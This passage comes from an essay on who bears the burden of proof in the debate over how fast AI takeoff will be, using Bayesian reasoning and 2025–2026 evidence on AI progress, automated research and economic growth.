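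The last three rows of the table show how much of this disagreement is about speed. Both groups thought very capable AI would probably exist by 2100, and their estimates of bad outcomes over a thousand years were fairly close. But their estimates of when AI will replace people as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. Rosenberg and colleagues list how long AI will take to far exceed human ability as one of the main sources of disagreement.

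The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so it isn't surprising that many still disagreed at the end. Also, 22 participants can't represent everyone who thinks about AI. Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

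The project was later published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute has also checked forecasts from the larger 2022 tournament that led to the project. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, so neither group can use its short-term record to shift the burden of proof to the other. The organisers hope that questions due in 2030 will show whether the most accurate forecasters hold different views about long-term risks (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*).

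### Beliefs about the history of technology

Mark Fisher and John Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes like this one depend less on technical knowledge than on how people read history. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt it. In their view, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions that science can't settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and people could recognise it, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether technological progress will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate.

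One example is a long argument between Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used. Kurzweil saw exponential growth in the history of technology, while Modis saw the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so it was hard to tell from the data alone who was right, and Kurzweil said they differed only over when the levelling off would come. Modis's curves were not a safe default either. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but it has since reached about 92% in the United States and is still rising.

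Fisher and Severini place a "high argumentative burden" on the transformationalists. They write that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must argue that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Those who hold the strongest form of the view must also be certain of all this.

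Anyone who calls the outcome inevitable takes on a heavy burden of proof, which is lighter for someone who only gives it a probability. The weaker claim requires enough progress in AI, not exponential progress in technology as a whole, and its proponents can partly check whether machines are capable of a scientist's work by giving them some. Sceptics who forecast steady growth or stagnation also need a theory of history, as the trouble with Modis's curve shows. None of the three questions is about how long takeoff would last.

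Fisher and Severini also stress the burden of proof because governments and companies that believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, which could make the belief come true. That is a reason to be careful about acting on the belief or spreading it, but it doesn't make AGI any less likely.

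## What a default is worth in probabilities

If people only want to know how likely a fast takeoff is, arguably nobody has a burden of proof. A court needs a burden of proof because it must reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor. Someone forming an opinion can give a fast takeoff a probability of, say, 15% and revise it as evidence comes in. A default is then just a prior, and anyone who proposes one, whether it favours a leap or gradual progress, has to explain where it came from.

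The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, defend this approach for arguments in general. They separate the force of an argument, which the likelihood ratio measures, from how convinced a listener ends up, which also depends on the listener's prior. They think the burden of proof is overused by theorists who treat people as either accepting or rejecting a claim, when belief comes in degrees.

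Even the criminal standard of proof can be analysed this way. *In the space of reasonable doubt* (Vorms and Hahn, 2019) starts from a definition that combines a degree of belief with a probability threshold for action. On that definition, the threshold exists because the court has to act, though the paper goes on to discuss the definition's limits.

### One argument, two defaults

Suppose that Ben and Clara discuss an argument for a fast takeoff and agree that its likelihood ratio is 5. Ben starts at 2%, because large jumps are rare in the history of technology. Clara starts at 30%, because she thinks AI is unlike earlier technologies. The argument multiplies each person's odds by five. Ben's go from 2:98 to 10:98, or about 9%, and Clara's go from 30:70 to 150:70, or about 68%. Further arguments of the same strength would have these effects:

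| Independent arguments, each with a ratio of 5 | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 30% |
| One | 9% | 68% |
| Two | 34% | 91% |
| Three | 72% | 98% |
| Four | 93% | Over 99% |

Clara's starting odds are 21 times Ben's, so their defaults matter more than the argument they are discussing. If the standard of proof is "more likely than not", the argument is enough to convince Clara but not nearly enough to convince Ben, even though neither has misjudged its strength. As Hahn and Oaksford point out, people with different priors can still agree about which arguments are strong, and if they don't, they must disagree about something besides their priors.

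Enough shared evidence would make the default unimportant, unless somebody starts with a probability of exactly 0 or 100%, which no evidence can change. But repeating a claim isn't evidence. Hahn and Oaksford give the example "God exists, because God exists", which is logically valid but changes nobody's mind. Restating that smooth progress is the default likewise has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The lower rows of the table also require the arguments to be independent. Yudkowsky lists AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as separate examples of sudden progress, but both came from DeepMind, and he suggests that AlphaFold 2 succeeded because only DeepMind knew how to combine so many pieces. If the same skill explains AlphaGo, the two programs are weaker evidence than two independent examples would be. Gradualists can also double-count evidence. Someone who sets a low prior on a leap because ships and chess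 programs improved steadily can't then cite them as further evidence against one.

### When a lack of proof is evidence

Each camp also cites the other's failure to prove its case as support for its own. Walton says the allocation of the burden of proof determines who can soundly do this, while Hahn and Oaksford say it depends on how likely the missing evidence was to turn up if the other side were right. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a bad argument because such a proof would be hard to find even if there were no ghosts, and because ghosts were improbable to begin with.

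A lack of side effects in tests can be good evidence that a drug is safe. Suppose the drug has a 50% chance of being toxic, and the tests catch 70% of toxic drugs and clear 90% of safe ones. A bad result makes the drug 87.5% likely to be toxic, and a clean result makes it 75% likely to be safe. The clean result is weaker evidence than the bad one, but it still makes safety more likely. If the tests caught only 10% of toxic drugs, they would clear toxic and safe drugs equally often, and a clean result would leave the probability of safety at 50%.

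Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give an everyday example. Someone asks whether Smith is coming to the staff picnic, and the organiser answers that he hasn't said he isn't. This answer is uninformative if nobody has replied yet, but if everyone has, Smith must be coming. In the study, 72 undergraduates rated how convincing they found arguments of this form, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 3.4, but an argument that a library book is on the shelf because the catalogue does not list it as missing averaged 6.2. Ratings show what people find convincing, not what is correct, but here they fit the theory, because a library catalogue is a fairly complete record and would probably list the book if it were missing.

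The same test applies to takeoff. Nobody has seen an AI go from human level to far beyond it within weeks, but nobody would have seen this yet even if it is going to happen, so the lack of examples is almost no evidence against a fast takeoff. The lack of a proof that takeoff will be slow doesn't support a fast one either, since such a proof would be hard to find even if takeoff will be slow.

AI Impacts' early search for jumps in technology is a less obvious case. Grace had taken the difficulty of finding examples as evidence that few existed. Suppose she started with a 50% chance that large jumps were common, and that a search would find few examples 95% of the time if they were rare. If a thorough search would find few only 5% of the time when jumps were common, then finding few should lower her estimate to 5%. If the search was so patchy that it would find few 80% of the time even when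 jumps were common, her estimate should fall only to 46%. The team later found many jumps, which suggests that the early search was closer to the patchy kind.

### Calling a prior the "outside view"

People often call a forecast about AI unlikely "on the outside view". The term originally meant setting aside the details of a case and looking at how often similar cases (the reference class) turned out a certain way. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed what people had come to mean by it, based on his memory of hundreds of conversations. The list included extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction, and reporting an intuition about how rare such things are. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive appeared both on this list and on his list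 of "inside views".

Kokotajlo objected that these methods get unearned credibility from the good reputation of forecasts based on reference classes. For example, someone might lower their own estimate because they think AI researchers are biased towards dramatic predictions. But they choose the size of the correction by intuition, and they may not have considered biases in the other direction. He also quoted a claim that people must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen an AGI takeoff. He thought this was "exactly backwards", because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to count.

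That is right if the reference class has to consist of takeoffs. A gradualist can use a broader class, such as new technologies in general, and AI Impacts collected data on one such class. But the broader the class, the more its user has to explain why AI belongs in it. Kokotajlo added, after a comment from Yudkowsky, that a proper reference class needs a large sample and a close resemblance to the case at hand, and that without these it is only an analogy.

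One reviewer of the post replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful term like "outside view", and suggested asking people what they mean by it. Kokotajlo found this "very sensible" but still advised dropping the term. Another reader still found it helpful to distinguish between arguments based on patterns and arguments about mechanisms, without assuming that either kind is better. The reviewer's milder advice seems sufficient for questions about the default. If someone who appeals to the outside view can't say which cases they counted, their prior is an intuition, and there is no more reason to treat it as the default than Yudkowsky's intuition.

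### A ceiling on the evidence from human evolution

Christiano explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees by saying that evolution was not selecting for usefulness. This explanation limits how strongly the gap can support jumps over smooth progress. If it would make such a gap nearly certain, the likelihood ratio in favour of jumps is at most about 1 ÷ p, where p is the explanation's probability if intelligence improves smoothly under direct selection.

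The table shows the highest probability of jumps that someone could reach from three different priors.

| p | Highest possible ratio | From 2% | From 10% | From 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4% | 18% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 9% | 36% | 68% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 29% | 69% | 90% |

These figures are ceilings. With p at 0.05, the ratio reaches 20 only if a gap was certain under jumps and almost impossible under smooth progress without Christiano's story. If smooth progress had a 20% chance of producing a gap in some other way, the ratio would be at most about 4, and a 10% prior could rise only to 32%. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* mentions one other way, an extremely lucky combination of mutations. Its improbability would be a weaker objection than it seems, because only a species that had been that lucky could ask about it. The ceiling is higher if Christiano's story makes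 a gap less than certain. If p is 0.5 but the story gives a gap only a 40% chance, the ceiling is 5 instead of 2.

Yudkowsky's reply that such stories often have low priors is in effect an argument for a low p. He agrees with Christiano that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. The doubtful part of the story, on which they disagree, is whether a trait that isn't under selection would leap this far even if intelligence improves smoothly under direct selection.

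The dispute over the strength of this evidence therefore depends on one number, p, which people can investigate. AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends in product features, which, taken at face value, suggests a p of about 0.7 and a ratio of at most 1.5. The researchers' choice of trends probably makes this p too high. It would have to be far lower to support Yudkowsky, but product features such as a ship's weight are also poor stand-ins for general intelligence.

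Even when people state probabilities, the implications can be hard to see. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave 50% to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had always selected for culture, and 30% to the claim that AI developers will continually pursue whatever makes their systems more capable. If the claims are independent, there is a 15% chance that both are true. One commenter asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff when he seemed to think Christiano's reply was 85% likely to fail.

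Ngo reasonably answered that in a long chain of arguments, people become less sure at each level that they are still arguing about the right thing. If an argument would raise the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 68% if relevant, but has only a one in four chance of being relevant, the overall probability is about 40%. Ngo's 50% also cannot simply be used as p, because he arrived at it after considering the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and using it to judge the same gap would count that evidence twice. The commenters also disagreed about whether simple changes that would help chimpanzees accumulate culture, if they exist, would favour a fast takeoff or a slow one. Until people settle that, a precise likelihood ratio is of little use.

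### No neutral starting point

Probability theory gives a rule for revising a prior but not for choosing one. Priors drawn from the history of technology include 1%, for a large jump in a given decade, and 24%, for a jump at some point in a technology's history. These are probabilities of different events, so choosing between them means deciding which event is the closer analogy for takeoff. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the 1% prior to about 5% and the 24% prior to about 61%.

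How we divide up the possibilities affects their probabilities even if we start from ignorance and treat them all as equally likely, which might seem fairer. Hahn and Oaksford discuss an urn that contains white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, with the coloured balls split equally between red and blue. The chance of drawing a white ball is a half if the possibilities are white and coloured, but a third if they are white, red and blue.

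Takeoff has the same problem. Suppose someone knows only that it will last between one month and ten years. If every length is equally likely, there is a 9% chance that it will last less than a year. If every speed is equally likely, where speed is one divided by length, the chance is 92%. Hahn and Oaksford reply that total ignorance is impossible, because any belief about one quantity commits people to beliefs about others, and that the starting point stops mattering once people have drawn enough balls from the urn. But nobody has observed a takeoff yet, and once somebody has, the forecast will be too late to help.

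Another objection, from Walton, is that these calculations need exact figures that people don't have. Hahn and Oaksford answer that people can use a coarse scale or a range, and check whether greater precision would change the conclusion. That works well when the range is narrow. But if the prior could be anywhere from 2% to 30% and the likelihood ratio from 2 to 10, the resulting probability could be anywhere from 4% to 81%. Nobody can establish a strong default from these figures alone.

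### Who has to answer what

Debates still need rules about who has to answer which point. Hahn and Oaksford accept this, since people who silence their opponents may never hear the strongest argument. In *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, Walton and Macagno (2010) go further and defend the burden of proof against the charge that theorists had borrowed it too hastily from law. They distinguish a global burden, which resembles a court's burden of persuasion, from local burdens that arise as people make and challenge particular claims.

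Walton and Macagno use an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A man wants an investor to put money into his property, and a rival opposes the deal. The investor will keep his money if he remains in doubt, so the owner has the global burden. Walton and Macagno add an exchange in which the owner cites a town planner who expects prices to rise, the rival objects that the planner is the owner's brother-in-law, and the owner replies that many other experts agree. The owner and the rival now each have something to answer, but the owner still has the global burden.

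The owner has that burden only because the investor must decide what to do with his money. If the investor just wanted to know whether the property would be profitable, he could settle on a probability of 40% and neither man would have lost the argument. So the example does not show that beliefs need a global burden. Local burdens are still useful, because an investor who never hears about the brother-in-law will trust the planner too much.

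In the takeoff debate, gradualists who cite past technologies should explain how they chose them, and critics who reject those examples should say what makes AI different. Walton and Macagno also distinguish disputes in which each side defends a thesis from those in which one side only doubts the other's. Yudkowsky and Christiano both make predictions, so both have to support them. Someone who only doubts that takeoff will be fast has less to defend, but if they predict that it will be slow, they have to support that prediction too.

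## What AI progress has done to the rival defaults

In 2018, AI Impacts rejected the arguments for a sudden jump, but it also listed what would make most of them more convincing. Christiano set a growth test for slow takeoff, he and Yudkowsky agreed on a bet, and Hanson and Yudkowsky made predictions throughout their several-hundred-page debate. AI has since progressed far enough that some of these can be checked.

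### What AI Impacts said would count

Some of the conditions concern biology or history. For example, AI Impacts would have taken the comparison with apes more seriously if individual people were radically better than apes on measures that evolution might have selected for. New AI systems are little evidence about that, but they do bear on these conditions:

| Condition | Evidence to late 2026 |
|---|---|
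| A substantial discontinuity in recent AI progress, on a measure people had already worked on | Steeper trends and some small jumps |
| A strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent feedback loop | AI is speeding up research at one leading company, but nobody knows how long this will last |
| Models of current relationships that imply very fast growth in intelligence | Several models imply it, but they depend on disputed inputs |
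| Strong reason to think intelligence unusually simple, and evidence that simple inventions cause jumps | Progress has relied heavily on more computing power |
| A special reason to expect a jump from AI's uneven skills, even though people can fill the gaps | AI is strong at coding and weak at research judgement |

An AI that matches people at their weakest skill may already be far better at others, so the first AI to replace people could bring a leap. AI Impacts replied that people can use the machine's strengths before then and supply the missing skills themselves. That describes AI research in 2026 fairly well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people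 at scoring philosophical arguments.

But the work left to humans then becomes the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad described. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly, the project would go ten times faster than without AI. If it then learned to do half of the remaining tenth just as quickly, the project would go 20 times faster. Small increases in the range of tasks AI can do could therefore have large effects once it can do almost all of the work, which is a reason to take this argument more seriously than AI Impacts did.

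### Steeper trends, small jumps

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its original data, METR (2026) found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The doubling time had shortened fairly gradually. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had calculated it as roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

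The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That increase took 20 months, when it would have taken 33 at the old pace. AI is now about 13 months ahead of its old trend on this measure, but it gained that lead over many releases, so this is a steeper trend rather than a discontinuity.

AI Impacts set its low default by counting discontinuities of more than ten years of past progress. Ten years at the old pace is 17 doublings, which would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks that occupy a person for about 65 working years. AI could drastically affect the world long before it made a jump that large. Measuring jumps in years of past progress makes them harder to find in a fast-moving field.

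The same is true of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Epoch reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from 169. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, five points is about four months of progress, and a ten-year jump would need 140 points. ProPakistani had reported a record of 161 in June. A rise of 13 points in five months is more than twice the earlier pace, though two record-setting models are weak evidence of a trend.

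Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more careful test from April. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. This resembles the pattern Grace noticed in older technologies, where changes of pace tend to coincide with jumps. A hyperbola, the shape expected from runaway feedback, did not predict best overall, but several accelerating curves did well on individual measures.

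The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The fourth, which allowed models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Whether something looks like a jump also depends on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This distortion can't explain the recent speed-up, since the best models had passed 30 minutes before it began. Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain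 than the doubling time, because a plausible systematic error in the human times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A more serious objection is that these tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but Naam found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The steeper trend is therefore well supported only for tasks with checkable answers.

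### Faster research at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

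Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR may have had good reasons for its conclusion, but everyone else has to rely largely on one index and on METR's judgement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of Anthropic's released models alone could also fit a single step up at its Mythos model, with no other change of pace. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and preferred a reading that combines a substantial jump at Mythos with a slope 1.63 times as steep afterward.

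Gradualists can count the finding as a success. Christiano predicted that AI would double the speed of AI research before it did anything more dramatic, and AI that makes research twice as fast has come before AI that makes it 100 times as fast. But he required the output of the whole field to double, and METR's figure for all developers falls short of that. People who expect an explosion can reply that AI Impacts wanted evidence of a loop that is now running.

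Few forecasters on either side expected AI progress to speed up so soon. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's figures that AI had been progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, their model's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November a less than 4% chance. Anyone whose default was that AI would progress at its old pace should have been even more surprised.

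### Christiano's growth test

Economic data have moved much less. Christiano's four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. At that rate, output doubles in about 16 and a half years. The figure covers only three months in one country, which produces about a quarter of the world's output. Part of the growth came from investment in building AI, which is evidence that companies expect AI to be valuable, but not that it already does much of the economy's work.

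Growth of 4.3% is weak evidence for any of the three views, since all of them allow for growth at this rate so far. Yudkowsky expected around 5% until AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano can answer that his test concerns which of two events comes first, and neither has happened yet. People who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies can say that growth looks normal because AI is a normal technology.

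Christiano's definition becomes more informative when combined with a date. If the first one-year doubling of world output began in January 2029, takeoff would be slow only if output had already doubled since January 2025. If it grew by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by 37% in both 2027 and 2028. If the one-year doubling began in January 2028 instead, and earlier growth was still 3% a year, output would have to grow by 83% in 2027. So anyone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2028 must either predict extraordinary growth in 2027 or expect a fast takeoff by this definition. Christiano could still be right about slow takeoff, but probably only if the most extreme changes are more than two years away.

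### When AI does the research

Very fast growth would require AI research to keep speeding up as AI does more of it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether this could happen through better software, without more chips. The answer depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

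Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as good does twice as much research per month. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. Progress accelerates until it approaches some limit if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
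|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 20 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 15 months |

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. That range covers almost every position in the takeoff debate. Even an r above 1 doesn't guarantee a takeoff within weeks. With an r of 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes about three years if the first doubling takes six months, and a little over four months if the first doubling takes three weeks.

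The assumption about chips may matter even more than r. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster thinking might just lengthen the queue for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights labour and computing power equally, research output is proportional to the square root of their product. Multiplying labour by ten then makes research only about three times as fast. If doubling the quality of software doubles labour but not chips, r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate, at least if researchers measured r over a period when labour and chips grew together.

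Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on its study of Anthropic, used this square-root model to estimate from the study how much AI helps researchers. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Squaring this gives a four- to ninefold increase in effective labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up faster, so Cotra raised her guess to about tenfold. Anthropic staff reported a similar figure, around twelvefold. Because her estimate assumes the square-root model, it isn't evidence that the model is right.

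Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divided the loop into three stages and asked what METR's finding implies for each:

- Better AI provides more research labour. He thought this link much stronger than he had before.
- More labour increases total research effort. The finding rules out the strictest bottleneck views, on which faster labour makes little difference unless computing power grows faster too. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later.
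- More effort produces better AI. He thought this link only a little stronger, since more effort explains most of the recent progress.

He called the evidence a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an explosion afterwards, which "still could go either way". In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he considered algorithms that help only in very large training runs, which might be hard to discover on a fixed stock of chips. He concluded that they make an explosion less likely, but probably not by much.

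The AI Futures Project's forecasters all now expect AI that could replace a leading company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Several of their methods give roughly these dates, but most rely on METR's estimate, the Epoch index or Anthropic's own reports, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

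Changing one assumption can also move the result by well over a year. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the project's model by separating two kinds of research judgement. One is knowing which small experiments will still work at a larger scale, which AI can learn from quick results. The other is knowing whether a measured gain matters in practice, which is harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the adapted model predicts that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything from June 2027. If it improves at the second kind a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029.

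AI Impacts asked for models of current relationships that suggest very fast growth, and researchers have supplied them. AI Impacts did not say what to do if some inputs gave explosive growth and equally reasonable ones gave gradual growth. These models are good reason to drop a very low prior on an intelligence explosion, but not to treat an explosion as the new default.

### Scoring old predictions

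Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. When Christiano wrote up the bet in 2022, he put the probability below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

A ratio of 16 to 8 should move someone who trusted the two forecasters equally to about 67% in Yudkowsky's favour. That is a modest shift, and both men thought the event unlikely. DeepMind's system had already scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, although it took up to three days on some problems. AI got better at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, but the win did not come from a last-minute leap in scores, which is what a gradualist would predict.

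The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky offers more predictions to check. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written about 15 years after the debate began, compares how much the outcome on each question would have surprised a believer in each view.

| Question | Better prediction |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky (no) |
| Would AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky (yes) |
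| Would AIs find it hard to share what they had learned? | Hanson (no) |
| Would improvements to one AI project mostly fail to help others? | Hanson (no) |
| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson (no) |

The retrospective concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall. The three questions he won are the ones most relevant to takeoff. Yudkowsky had guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. If that were true, an AI could improve itself enormously without more hardware. But developers made most of their progress by using far more computing power, which takes time and money to obtain.

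METR's findings complicate this verdict. Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could speed up its competitors, which supports Hanson's view that improvements in one project can help another. But secrecy can keep improvements inside one company even when they would work elsewhere, so Yudkowsky could be wrong about the technical barrier but still right that progress will be local.

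Verdicts on shorter-term forecasts can change quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress had reached only about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75%. By November, the AI Futures Project thought that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Cotra predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called this much too conservative after a model reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November estimate of 27 hours, on different tasks, is close to her original forecast.

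### What would separate the defaults

The pace of AI research over the next year should provide a test. In Christiano's illustration, the second doubling of research speed takes six months and the third takes three. On that schedule, if Anthropic's progress was about twice its old pace in October 2026, it would reach four times the old pace by April 2027 and eight times by July. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion. If the pace settled in that range after AI had taken over most of the research, that would favour Thorstad's scepticism. Reaching eight times the old pace would count heavily against it, but wouldn't show whether Christiano or Yudkowsky was right, since both expect research to accelerate.

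Economic growth is a better test between those two. Christiano's forecast would look much better if world output grew by 10% or more in a year while companies still needed human researchers, and Yudkowsky's would look much better if AI could already do all AI research while growth remained below 5%. Slow adoption could also explain the second result, so that result would be the strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast if the same AI then became far more capable within months.

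The size of individual steps also matters. A new model that beat the previous record on Epoch's index by 30 points, about two years of progress at the earlier rate, would be a far larger jump than any described above, and more notable if its developer had not used far more computing power. Steady gains of a few points from several companies would support the gradual default. For the rest of the economy, the best evidence would be progress on work that nobody can check automatically, such as choosing which research to pursue.

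AI companies may already hold some of the most useful evidence. Davidson guesses that they measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and he has asked them to publish data that would help outsiders judge whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

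## Whether unequal stakes change who must prove what

Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely can still want to prepare for one. A fast takeoff could be catastrophic if nobody is ready, because there would be no time to catch up. If takeoff is slow, the preparation will have wasted some money and effort. On this argument, people who want to prepare need to show only that the probability of a fast takeoff is above a fairly low threshold, not that a fast takeoff is likely.

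### When preparation is worth its cost

Let p be the probability of a fast takeoff, L the loss that successful preparation would avert, and C the cost of preparing. Preparation might fail, so let s be the chance that it works if takeoff is fast. Its expected benefit is p × s × L, so it is worthwhile if

p × s × L > C

or, in other words, if p is above C ÷ (s × L). Suppose that L is 100 and C is 1. If preparation always works, the threshold for p is 1%. If it works one time in ten, the threshold is 10%.

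Preparing for a fast takeoff might also do harm, H, if takeoff is slow. Preparation is then worthwhile only if p × s × L exceeds C + (1 − p) × H, so the threshold for p is (C + H) ÷ (s × L + H).

| Chance that preparation works | Harm if takeoff is slow | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 5 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 40% |

Christiano's estimate of about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff is above the 10% threshold but below the 40% one. Hanson's estimate of well under 1% for foom is below them all, though it is for a narrower scenario. A gradualist could therefore agree that the stakes are very unequal, accept Christiano's estimate, and still reject a particular measure because it probably wouldn't work or would do too much harm. Each measure has its own threshold, so the same estimate may justify writing an emergency plan but not a long pause.

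Higher stakes reduce the evidence people need before they act, but they don't make a fast takeoff more likely. Raising L from 100 to 1,000 would cut the threshold for acting from 10% to 1%. Ben, from the earlier example, starts with a 2% probability of a fast takeoff. He would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 49 to think it more likely than not, but a ratio of about 5.4 would take him to the 10% threshold. Clara starts at 30%, so she should already be preparing. Anyone who wants her to stop needs evidence that is almost four times as probable if takeoff is slow as if it is fast. The stakes can therefore determine who has to supply more evidence, but only together with a prior.

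### How sure a scientist needs to be

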